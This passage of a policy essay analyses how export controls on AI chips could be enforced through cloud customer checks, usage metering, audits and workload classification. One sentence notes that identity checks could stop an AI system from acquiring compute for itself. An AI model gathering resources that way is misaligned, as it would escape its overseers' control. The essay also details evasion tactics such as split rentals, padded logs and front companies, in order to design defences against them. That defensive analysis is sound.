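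Egan and Heim chose this deliberately because they wanted to find developers of the most advanced models and expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold. Only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023. The remote access rule's limit is low enough that many medium-sized customers may fall near it, so an operator can't count on most customers being clearly above or below it.

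Egan and Heim propose that providers identify the beneficial owners of any customer above a compute threshold, verify them against registries, record the purpose of the work and, where relevant, investigate anyone subletting the chips. Providers would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile, which could include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Egan and Heim also argue that checking whether a customer is a legitimate legal entity could stop an AI system from acquiring compute for itself.

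### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme on 29 January 2024. The scheme originated in a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked a target, and moved to new servers before investigators could identify them. Foreign resellers made this easier because they might not record their customers' identities. The October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, extended the scheme to large training runs.

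Under the proposal, American IaaS providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) adds that providers would have to identify the beneficial owner of every account, including American ones. Providers would also have to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good enough program to deter abuse.

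The most basic objection was that serious criminals would get past the checks. Some companies had already told the department this in 2021, and *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the department had not explained what an adequate program would require and had ignored how little customer information some providers can access. According to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, others warned that good-faith AI developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the checks.

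The proposal seems to have stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. As of April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* listed no later step, such as a final rule or a withdrawal.

Even a final version would have had a large gap. It would have covered Oracle's data centers in Johor but not Indosat's in Jakarta, unless Indosat was reselling an American provider's capacity.

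### The seller's check on the data center's check

The remote access rule gets around this limit by working through the supply of chips. Under the rule, the operator should check its tenants, and the company selling it chips should obtain information about those checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a data center customer. An exporter that asks only for the operator's name, address and statement of end use may therefore have done too little, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out.

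If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed under the rule to know that the chips are for a prohibited use. The seller needs a licence unless it rebuts this presumption before shipping, perhaps with records from another source. A server maker that once benefited from not asking about its buyer's tenants now has to know who they are to sell without a licence.

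BIS had used similar ideas before. In October 2024 it told banks to screen their customers' customers in some cases (Mondaq, *New BIS Guidance To Financial Institutions On Best Practices For Compliance*, 2024). It also warned that a customer's refusal to name its owners or end users could by itself give a bank knowledge of a violation. Since January 2026, companies seeking case-by-case review to export certain chips to China have had to show that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

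The presumption works better when information is missing than when it is false. If the operator sends its chip supplier a file that lists the two resellers but includes nothing about their tenants, the supplier can see that the file is incomplete and should ask for more. But if a reseller has accepted forged shareholder records, the file will look complete and show two companies with local owners. The supplier then has no obvious reason to refuse the sale, though it might still be liable if other warning signs made Chinese control highly probable.

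Resellers have a business reason to withhold their customers' names, since an operator could use the names to approach those customers directly. The operator can require disclosure in the contract before it hands over any chips. Katten also recommends contractual bans on resale to restricted customers, with rights to audit the customer and to suspend or end the service. Such a contract lets auditors examine the KYC files, but they will need other records to establish who actually used the chips.

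### Nvidia's reported 51% rule

Five people with knowledge of the matter told the *Financial Times* about Nvidia's instruction to cloud partners, which sets a 51% minimum for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Sales staff and regional managers reportedly began passing on the instruction orally in the summer of 2026. It applies worldwide, but only to new contracts.

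The reports differ on what Nvidia counts. Tom's Hardware refers to services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* at one point refers to revenue. These can give different results. Suppose Chinese customers rent 45% of an operator's chips and pay 40% more per chip than everyone else. Their share of revenue is

(45 × 1.4) ÷ (45 × 1.4 + 55) ≈ 53%,

so the operator meets a 51% rule for capacity but breaks one for revenue. Either way, the rule measures the mix of customers and not what they do with the chips. An operator could comply while one Chinese tenant trained a model for the military. Another could break the rule by hosting a dozen Chinese online shops.

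The rule may still reduce Chinese access, because operators in Southeast Asia reportedly struggle to attract enough other customers. This shortage also gives them a reason to accept a Singapore front company as Singaporean without looking further. A quota also increases the reward for disguising a customer's nationality. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to check ownership itself or have someone else do it.

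### What banks have learned

Banks have decades of experience checking who their customers are. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, they must identify customers and beneficial owners, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive.

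Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so a common way to avoid a report was to divide larger sums among several days or accounts. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. The two 700-chip rentals closely resemble structuring.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that enforces these rules, had such lasting trouble with shell companies that it created a register of beneficial owners, which began in January 2024. Egan and Heim hoped that the register would help compute providers too. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were most of the companies it was meant to cover. The register also depends on truthful filings, so if a nominee claims to be the real owner, a provider that checks the register will find the nominee listed as the owner.

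Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. FinCEN, the agency that oversees the American institutions, had a 2024 budget of $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. On these figures, the institutions spent almost 180 times as much as the agency, so nearly all the cost fell on the businesses doing the checks.

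These figures don't measure how much crime the checks prevent. The Bank of Boston case shows that penalties can make companies file reports, but not that the reports catch criminals. The case is still relevant to BIS, because operators and chip sellers are unlikely to trace owners carefully if nobody punishes them for failing to.

Banks also have help that compute providers lack. Governments coordinate their standards through the Financial Action Task Force, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. An operator in Jakarta that suspects its tenant shares a parent with a tenant in Johor has no comparable body to ask. But compute has one large advantage in that a bank may have millions of customers, while relatively few companies rent hundreds of advanced chips. Egan and Heim suggest that officials could investigate some of these companies directly,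 and that rewards for whistleblowers could help. An employee of the Dubai tenant would know who gives the orders even if all its documents were in order.

### Cost, privacy and nationality

Small clouds object that they can't afford banking-style compliance, but the burden depends on the size of the rental. If a full ownership check cost $20,000, an invented figure, it would be about 0.14% of a year's rent for 700 H100s at $2.35 an hour each. For a customer with eight H100s, who pays about $165,000 a year, it would be 12%. Providers could therefore do a basic check on small customers and trace ownership fully only for larger ones.

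A size limit gives customers a reason to split orders to stay below it (structuring), but it also makes doing so more work. If full checks began at 50 chips, a covered company would need sixteen front companies, each with 49 H100s, to exceed 12 million TPP without a full check. Each front would need its own papers, bank account and plausible business. A basic check that recorded the payer and the ultimate parent might be enough to connect the fronts.

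The smallest operators can't exceed the limit even if Chinese companies rent all their chips. But their chip suppliers still have to consider BIS's 50% test and will want to know about any dominant tenant.

Privacy is a more serious problem. Egan and Heim's list includes owners' birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers, which thieves could misuse. The law firm Parker Poe (2026), writing about the Affiliates Rule, warned that European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may bar companies from obtaining ownership data that BIS wants. The remote access rule could put an operator in the same position, since it treats being unable to answer much like refusing to answer.

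Providers can reduce the conflict by passing on less customer information. A chip seller needs to know where a tenant's parent has its headquarters and whether anyone in a restricted country controls it, but doesn't need the owners' passports. The tenant's bank, which has probably already seen the passports, could confirm both facts. This would not help where a Chinese law forbids cooperation, and the operator may then have to choose between keeping the tenant and receiving its next shipment of chips.

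The two resellers could find out that their customers share a parent company without exchanging customer lists, using an encryption technique called private set intersection. Each reseller encrypts the registration numbers of its customers' ultimate parents with its own secret key and sends the results to the other, which encrypts them again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the result, so a number on both lists produces two identical codes. The resellers learn that they share a customer group but learn nothing about each other's remaining customers. They can then tell the operator how many chips that group rents from each of them.

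This works only if both providers have traced ownership correctly, because the tenants' own registration numbers would not match. American competition law may also limit what rival providers can share. Egan and Heim note that the US authorities have approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats, and they ask for similar guidance on sharing information about compute customers.

The complaint about discrimination is strongest against blunt rules such as Nvidia's. Asked about the 51% report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" treatment of companies from all countries. The remote access rule also deliberately treats Chinese companies differently, but its tests concern headquarters, location and control, not citizenship. Chinese citizenship alone does not bring someone who lives and owns a business in Singapore under the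 rule.

A cautious operator might turn that person away anyway, because refusing a customer costs less than investigating one. This would be unfair and would not work well as a control. The covered parent can hire a Singaporean director for its front company, so a nationality check would reject the honest business owner and approve the front.

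## Measuring and auditing what each customer used

Even a thorough customer file is current only as of the last check, and it doesn't show how much computing the customer used afterward. Operators mostly measure this already, since they charge by the chip and the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which draws on interviews with six commercial providers, found that both large and small companies often collect detailed usage data to run their services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these billing and usage records as ready to use for oversight now, unlike most of the twenty mechanisms it surveys.

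### From chip-hours to operations

Metering joins three kinds of record under one customer identifier. The allocation log lists which chips an account had and when. Billing records give the chip-hours it paid for, and telemetry (the measurements that machines report about themselves) shows how hard those chips worked. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers combine the three to calculate each customer's total:

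FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

Take the Singapore tenant with 700 H100s. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so at 40% utilization it performs

989.5 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 × 700 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Dubai tenant performs the same amount of computation, so the Chinese parent of both tenants gets about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total (each tenant's figure is 2.15 × 10^24 before rounding). That is roughly 4% of the 10^26-operation threshold in the 2023 executive order.

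The operator knows the number of chips and the length of the rental almost exactly, but often has to guess the utilization. For the same invoice, the Singapore tenant's total falls to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilization and rises to 3.2 × 10^24 at 60%.

If the provider can't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying the billed chip-hours by a default rate, or estimating the work from power consumption. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes theoretical estimates, based only on what hardware a customer had and for how long, from empirical ones, based on measurements. The measurements can come from counters inside the chips, traffic to the chips' memory, the network or power meters. A busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, but its consumption doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, so power is only a rough guide, and someone has to calibrate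 the relationship for each type of chip.

The theoretical estimate is still useful as an upper limit. Even at 100% utilization, which no real job reaches, 700 H100s could do only 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A regulator worried only about runs of 10^26 FLOP could ignore this tenant without measuring further.

Measured utilization can also mislead, because "utilization" has two meanings. Common monitoring tools report the share of time a chip was doing anything, but the formula uses the share of its peak speed that it reached. A chip can be busy every second of a training run and still average 40% of its peak speed, since it spends much of the time waiting for data. In that case, an auditor who enters the tool's 100% reading in the formula will overstate the work by a factor of 2.5.

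Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so the Singapore tenant alone would do 4.3 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit at 40% utilization. A provider that rents out bare metal can't see which format a tenant uses. A TPP score is the same for both formats, but the 10^26 threshold counted operations regardless of format.

None of this uncertainty affects the 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule. That limit applies to capacity, and the operator can check it from the allocation log without knowing whether the chips did anything. BIS's 50% test is less clear, because half of a site's compute could mean half the chips or half the work. Suppose a Chinese tenant has 450 of a site's 1,000 chips and runs them at 60%, while everyone else averages 40%. The tenant has 45% of the capacity but does

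(450 × 0.60) ÷ (450 × 0.60 + 550 × 0.40) ≈ 55%

of the work.

A limit on work would catch a customer that runs a modest cluster for a long time. At 40% utilization, the Singapore tenant would pass 10^25 operations after about fourteen months, while its capacity stayed below 12 million TPP. But a customer can easily avoid the limit by changing providers. A developer could rent 25,000 H100s for 30 days from each of four companies in turn and move its partly trained model from one to the next. Each company would count about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, for a combined total slightly above 10^26. No provider's total would look alarming, but each provider could see that its customer had enough chips to reach the threshold in four months. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers track the rate as well as the total.

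### Making the whole site add up

An operator can meter every declared customer correctly and still leave one out. To find the missing customer, an auditor has to account for the chips' total hours. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a process in which the data center keeps a registry of what its chips did and a verifier checks the entries. The data center then shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for anyone to have broken the rules.

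The site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its accounts might look like this, with invented figures for everything except the two tenants and the total:

| What the chips did | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Jobs of the two tenants with 700 chips each | 3.02 |
| Jobs of all other customers | 14.04 |
| Repairs and tests | 0.44 |
| Nothing, according to the logs | 2.30 |
| Unknown: no entry in the logs | 1.80 |
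| Total | 21.60 |

The unexplained 1.8 million chip-hours equal 833 chips running for the whole period, or about 13.2 million TPP, so a forbidden tenant above the limit could have used them. They are much less of a concern when looking for a run of 10^26 operations, because even at peak speed such a run needs 28 million H100-hours, more than the whole site has in 90 days. The run could still combine unexplained hours from many sites, so a verifier looking for one has to add up those hours across sites.

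A gap in the usage logs can have an innocent cause, such as a logging server that crashed for a week. Power readings would help show whether the affected machines were running during the gap. If they drew little power, the operator probably only has bad records, but if they were running hard, somebody was using them.

Someone hiding a job would do better to record the chips as idle, so that the account has no gap. Suppose an idle chip and its share of the server draw 0.3 kilowatts, and a busy one draws 1.2. Secretly using all 2.3 million idle hours would then consume about 2.1 million extra kilowatt-hours, about 9% more than the logs imply for the site. The auditor might not detect this from the electricity bill, because they may not know the average draw of a busy chip to within 9%. Metering each server separately would make the job much easier to detect, since a supposedly idle server would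 be drawing about four times what it should. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes such meters on the units that distribute power to the servers, together with cameras and packaging that reveals tampering.

Padding is harder to detect. An operator could declare that a job ran at 20% utilization for three weeks when it ran at 60% for one week, and give the other two weeks to a hidden customer. The chip-hours would add up, and the servers would have been busy at the logged times. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises this problem and also the reverse, that an honest operator may fail the test. A company that serves a model to users often runs its chips well below their best throughput to keep answers fast. If the auditor assumes a higher rate, the company will seem to have performed operations that it can't account for.

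A verifier could rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see how long they should have taken. Scher and Thiergart discuss this, but it would require a data center that both parties trust with the customer's code and data, which they call "a tall order". Without such a data center, the site account works best against a user who needs many chips for a long time, and a small job can fall within the margin of error.

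### Customers who spread their work

A complete account of one site leaves out whatever the same customer rents elsewhere. If the Chinese parent rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, it would have 7,000 chips and could do about 2.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, while each provider would record a tenth of that. Slow links between sites used to make it very hard to combine such clusters for a single training run, but new training methods have made it easier.

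In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step. In DiLoCo and related methods, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The clusters then send each other a summary of how their copies have changed, combine the changes and continue from the same point. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods tolerate clusters dropping out and rejoining, and that they seem to work better as models get larger.

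The largest public example is a model with 72 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part, and participants came and went during the run. Each participant trained for 30 steps before sending an update, and sent only the most important changes at low precision, which made the update more than 146 times smaller. A full update at 32 bits per parameter would be 288 gigabytes, so the compressed one was about 2 gigabytes.

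The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the data and training recipes differed. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind today's leading models.

The amount of computing was modest. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

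6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Singapore tenant could do that much in about 20 days. Training runs on home equipment are smaller still. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days without any of them ever holding the whole model. By the same rule, the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

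Nobody has publicly trained a model this way at anything near 10^26 operations, which is about 200 times the *Covenant-72B* run. But a company with a few dozen rented clusters has an easier task than these projects did, because it trusts all its clusters, each has hundreds of matching chips, and none leaves halfway through. Regulators would be unwise to assume that a tenant can't combine scattered clusters. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that groups of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so verifiers might have to monitor fairly small data centers.

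*Governing Through the Cloud* was more optimistic about thresholds. It argued that a reporting threshold slightly above the largest existing models would be hard to avoid, because each new generation needs about ten times as much computing. To avoid it, a developer would have to find more than ten suitable providers and go unnoticed at all of them. This is a good argument for a threshold like 10^26, but not for a limit of 758 H100s, because many more companies can supply clusters of that size.

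Low-communication training also makes network records less revealing. A provider normally knows how much data a customer sends out of the building, which can suggest that machines elsewhere are working on the same job. An occasional 2-gigabyte transfer is easy to overlook among a customer's routine downloads.

### Sharing usage records between providers

Providers can close some of this gap by pooling their records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform for this, modeled on banking. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions tell one another about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A bank that sees one odd payment can then ask another bank about the rest of the pattern.

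That arrangement is voluntary and begins with a suspicion, which a well-divided rental may never give any provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that, to protect customers' privacy, providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The parent with ten rentals would probably never trigger such a report. To catch it, providers would have to routinely share at least a short summary for every customer above a certain size, giving the customer's ultimate parent, the chip model, the number of chips and the dates.

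The summary shouldn't give FLOP as the only measure. If one provider assumes 30% utilization and another 50%, they will report different totals for identical rentals. It would be better for providers to report chip-hours and let one central body convert them to FLOP using the same formula.

A voluntary system would also mostly attract providers with nothing to hide, because those that depend on questionable tenants would stay away. A government could require membership as a condition for buying chips, but the platform would still cover only rented capacity. Ansari notes that provider records miss the chips a company runs on its own premises. And if a provider lists the wrong parent company for a customer, the platform will add that customer's usage to the wrong total.

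### Records an auditor can trust

Auditors need records from people with different interests, because a company can make all its own records agree. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), on export compliance audits, advises auditors to ask who supplied each document and what pressures that person was under.

| Record | Who creates it | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
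| Allocation log | The operator, or a reseller with its own scheduler | Invoices, logins, power readings |
| Invoices and payments | The operator and the customer's bank | Bank statements, hours in the allocation log |
| Chip telemetry | Software on the server, which a bare-metal tenant may control | Power readings for the same server |
| Power readings | Meters in the racks; the electricity company for the whole site | Each other, and the hours logged as busy |
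| Network totals | The operator's switches and the telecommunications company | Each other, and the customer's stated activity |

*Governing Through the Cloud* judged that customers can fake many identity details but would find it very difficult or impossible to change billing data. They could disguise a job's power use and network traffic, with some loss of efficiency. These judgments assume an honest provider. A dishonest operator can alter nearly everything in the table except the records held by the bank, the electricity company and the telecommunications company.

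Chips with protected counters of their own operations would reduce this dependence on the operator. The H100 already counts operations and measures memory traffic and power, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against a determined cheat because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

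*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a provider has unusually strong reasons to file false reports when it and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. An operator that gets most of its rent from one tenant has a similar incentive.

An operator can at least make its logs tamper-evident, so that nobody can quietly rewrite them later. A simple way takes three steps:

1. At the end of each day, software condenses the log into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
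2. The software puts that code at the top of the next day's log, so every day's code depends on all the earlier days.
3. The operator sends the code to an outside auditor the same evening.

If the operator waits until June to rewrite its entries for 3 March, the codes for that day and every day since will no longer match the auditor's copies. The auditor learns nothing about customers from these codes, because nobody can reconstruct the log from them. However, the method also protects entries that were false when they were written. If an operator records a forbidden tenant under another company's name on 3 March, the codes will still match in June. Hardware that signs a statement about each job would make it harder to invent such an entry.

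Keeping records for years takes little storage. One power reading per minute from each of 10,000 chips adds up to about 5.3 billion readings a year, or roughly 40 gigabytes. US export rules generally require companies to keep records of a transaction for five years. For leased chips, that period should start when the lease ends, because Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often sign leases of five to seven years. If it started when each entry was logged, the operator could delete the first logs of a seven-year lease before the tenant left.

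Customers have good reasons to limit who reads the logs. A competitor that knows the size and timing of a company's training runs can work out when the company's next model will be ready. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests making summary data available to regulators on request and keeping the details confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. For most purposes an auditor needs to know the customer's parent company, the number of chips and the hours used, so the customer doesn't have to share its code or data.

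### How an audit would work

The auditor begins with the list of chips from a location check and the total of 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator has covered its gap of 1.8 million hours by adding invented jobs to the accounts of real customers. The site account now adds up. The auditor can pick chip-hours at random, for example chip 4,117 between two and three in the morning on 9 May. For each one, the operator must produce the allocation entry, the invoice, the payment and the server's power reading, and the auditor asks the customer to confirm the job. About 8.3% of the hours are false, so the chance that thirty random picks include at least one of them is

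1 − 0.917^30 ≈ 93%.

The power reading alone won't expose the false entry, because the hidden tenant kept the server busy. The missing payment or the named customer's denial might expose it. But if the named customer is part of the scheme and pays the bill, all the records will match.

The auditor should also work in the other direction, tracing money that reached the operator's bank account to the chips it paid for, because a hidden tenant has to pay somehow. This would miss a joint venture partner that receives its share of the chips without a monthly bill, so auditors should read shareholder agreements as well as rental contracts.

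China's national computing statistics already rely on quarterly reports from operators, random inspections of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities' checks of electricity and traffic meters, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). The statistics measure how much capacity each region has, not who uses it, but the system shows that a government can run such checks across a very large industry. However, if inspectors drew a new random tenth of the rooms every quarter, a particular room would have only about a 34% chance of a visit within a year.

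An outside auditor can review the operator's customer checks during the same visit. In Avellar and Grunewald's version of a KYC audit, an accredited firm writes a standardized report on each large customer, covering the customer's owners, the sites and intended use, the results of list screening, and how the company resolved any warning signs. Companies upload the reports to a BIS platform, which compares them with licences and shipping records and flags customers without a report. BIS staff then read the high-risk reports.

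The platform can only flag customers that are reported to it. A company can avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer has crossed the size threshold, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it has an incentive to do so. Shipping records help when the customer is buying chips, but they don't list a data center's tenants, so an audit of rentals also needs the site account. Comparing the site account with the KYC files could reveal, for example, a tenant with 2,000 chips who is missing from the KYC files, which neither record would show alone.

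Reports can also arrive too late. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's computing to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. A tenant that rents chips for 90 days from early January would be gone by April, about three months before a report at the end of June. A prompt notice when a customer's capacity passes a set level would give the government time to act, and the twice-yearly reports could then be used to check that the notices were complete.

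### Who would do the auditing

BIS has too few people to do this itself. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, 2026) reports that one export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and that the agency makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. Its enforcement budget has not grown in real terms, and its computer systems are out of date. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general found BIS wasn't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up. Salehi, a former inspector general of another agency, expects such findings to lead to stricter enforcement, but stricter enforcement requires staff.

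Aarne and Grunewald propose that private firms do most of the auditing. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their plans, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. This could be a condition of an export licence or a licence exemption. Large accounting firms, manufacturers, new specialists, and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas could apply for accreditation.

About 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost. Running the scheme would take a BIS team of 6 to 14 people, though Aarne and Grunewald call the staffing estimate highly uncertain. If BIS did the inspections itself, the 840 visits a year would equal more than half the number of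 checks it does now.

These figures are for checking that chips are still in place. They imply about $3,000 per inspection, too little to cover reconciling three months of logs, invoices and power readings. If a full usage audit cost an illustrative $50,000, 840 of them would cost $42 million a year. That is still less than 0.1% of the chips' price, so cost is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

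A more serious difficulty is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports violations may lose the client, and importers will soon learn which firms ask the fewest questions. Aarne and Grunewald's safeguard is that BIS can penalize an auditor that fails to carry out its approved plan. This should deter auditors from skipping visits, but it does less to prevent leniency, because an auditor can complete every step in the plan and still accept a poor explanation for 1.8 million missing chip-hours.

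BIS could assign auditors at random from the accredited list and pay them from a fund that all importers pay into. It could also have a second firm repeat a small share of the audits without warning. Random assignment would remove the competition for clients that Aarne and Grunewald's proposal relies on to make auditors develop cheaper methods. That loss seems acceptable because audits cost so little compared with the chips that an auditor's independence matters more than a lower fee.

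BIS has some experience with reports from data centers, through the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports of its former Data Center Validated End User programme. Aarne and Grunewald point out that BIS's wider validated end-user programme already involves most of the tasks needed to supervise auditors, including vetting companies, analyzing their reports, arranging site visits and withdrawing approval. The monthly reports that the remote access rule requires for some shipments come from suppliers and describe deliveries, so they can't replace regular reports from the sites.

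BIS could restore site reports through its licences. An operator now needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. BIS could grant it on condition that the operator keeps tamper-evident logs, reports each customer's chip-hours and accepts an auditor whom BIS selects. An operator that hides its Chinese tenants would not apply. To find it, BIS would need a tip from someone who works for the operator, or a way to audit data centers that have not applied for a licence.

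## Telling what kind of work is running from outside signals

A usage audit can show that the Singapore tenant ran 700 H100s for 90 days, but not whether it trained a model, served one to users or simulated the weather. The kind of work makes no difference under most of the remote access rule, because the 12 million TPP limit covers capacity for almost any use. But the rule exempts chips that only rank products or content, and the 2023 executive order applied its 10^26 threshold to training runs. An operator that has no right to read its tenants' code can try to infer the kind of job from power draw, memory use and network traffic. Researchers call this workload classification.

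### Signals from training

Training a large language model repeats the same loop many thousands of times:

1. Each group of chips runs its own copy of the model on a different batch of text.
2. Each group calculates how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions.
3. The groups send each other these corrections and average them.
4. Every group applies the average, so that all the copies match again.

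One loop often takes several seconds. The chips do most of their arithmetic in the first two steps and spend part of the third waiting for the network, so their power draw rises and falls together across the whole cluster. The hourly average stays high and nearly constant, day and night, for weeks.

Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, slightly more than one rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws. A landlord with only the building's electricity meter could easily miss a run of that size today.

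Network traffic reveals more, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. For a model with 70 billion parameters that is

70 × 10^9 × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1 terabytes,

and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so at least 14 chips must share each copy. The chips can divide the arithmetic within each layer of the model, in which case they exchange partial results many times per loop, usually inside one server. They can also take different layers, so that data passes along a chain of servers. On top of this comes the exchange between copies in step 3. An operator that sees thousands of chips trading large, regular bursts of data with each other, and very little with the outside world, has good reason to suspect training.

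O'Gara and colleagues likewise consider fast links between chips a key requirement for training leading models, so a cluster's layout offers evidence of its use even before anyone measures the traffic. The 2023 executive order also took network speed into account. While in force, it required reports only on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second.

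### Serving, ranking and simulation

Serving the same model takes far less memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 140 gigabytes, so two H100s can hold a copy. The copies don't need to exchange corrections, so the cluster looks like many small, separate groups of chips, each with its own stream of questions and answers. Power draw rises and falls with user demand, for example peaking in the evening and reaching a low at four in the morning.

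Serving also uses the chips differently. To write one token, a model must read all its parameters from memory. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes, which gives

989.5 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and each parameter takes up two bytes, so a chip serving one user does about one operation per byte. It would have to serve nearly 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. With 32 users, it reaches about 11% of its peak speed. Training gets much closer to the peak because it processes thousands of tokens each time the chip reads a parameter from memory. A serving cluster also gets much closer while processing users' questions, because it can process all of a question's tokens at once.

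An operator can learn much less from how full the memory is, because serving software often reserves nearly all of it in advance. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic is a better signal. According to Ansari, the H100's built-in counters can provide this ratio and the traffic on the links between chips, but a tenant on bare metal can withhold those readings.

Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees next, have traditionally relied on tables with one row of numbers for each user and each item. A table of 5 billion rows, with 256 four-byte numbers in each, takes about 5.1 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 64 H100s. A request reads only a few rows, but they may be spread across many chips, so the work involves many scattered reads and small exchanges between chips, with little arithmetic.

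Scientific simulations are easy to confuse with AI training if one looks only at power, since both can run at full load for weeks. Their network traffic often differs, however. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks, and each block mostly exchanges data with its neighbors. Many simulations also use 64-bit numbers, while AI developers prefer 16 bits or fewer.

| Kind of job | Power draw | Memory and arithmetic | Network traffic |
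|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | High and steady for weeks, with short dips across the whole cluster | Much arithmetic for each byte read | Heavy, regular exchange among all the chips; little with the outside |
| Serving a language model | Follows users' activity | Little arithmetic per byte while writing | Steady questions and answers; little between copies |
| Traditional recommender | Follows users' activity | Huge tables, scattered reads | Many small exchanges between chips; short answers |
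| Scientific simulation | Often high and steady | Often 64-bit numbers | Mostly between neighboring blocks; large results saved to storage |
| Reinforcement learning | A mixture of serving and training | Much like serving for most chips | New parameters sent repeatedly to the chips that write |

### Where the patterns overlap

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train models to reason. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts looks like serving, and it could take 80% of the training run's chip-hours, an invented but plausible share. Unlike in serving, the questions don't come from outside users, and the chips that write the attempts need new parameters after each update, 140 gigabytes for every copy of the 70-billion-parameter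 model. A developer could rent these chips from one provider and the chips that update the parameters from another, which would give the first provider even less reason to call the job training.

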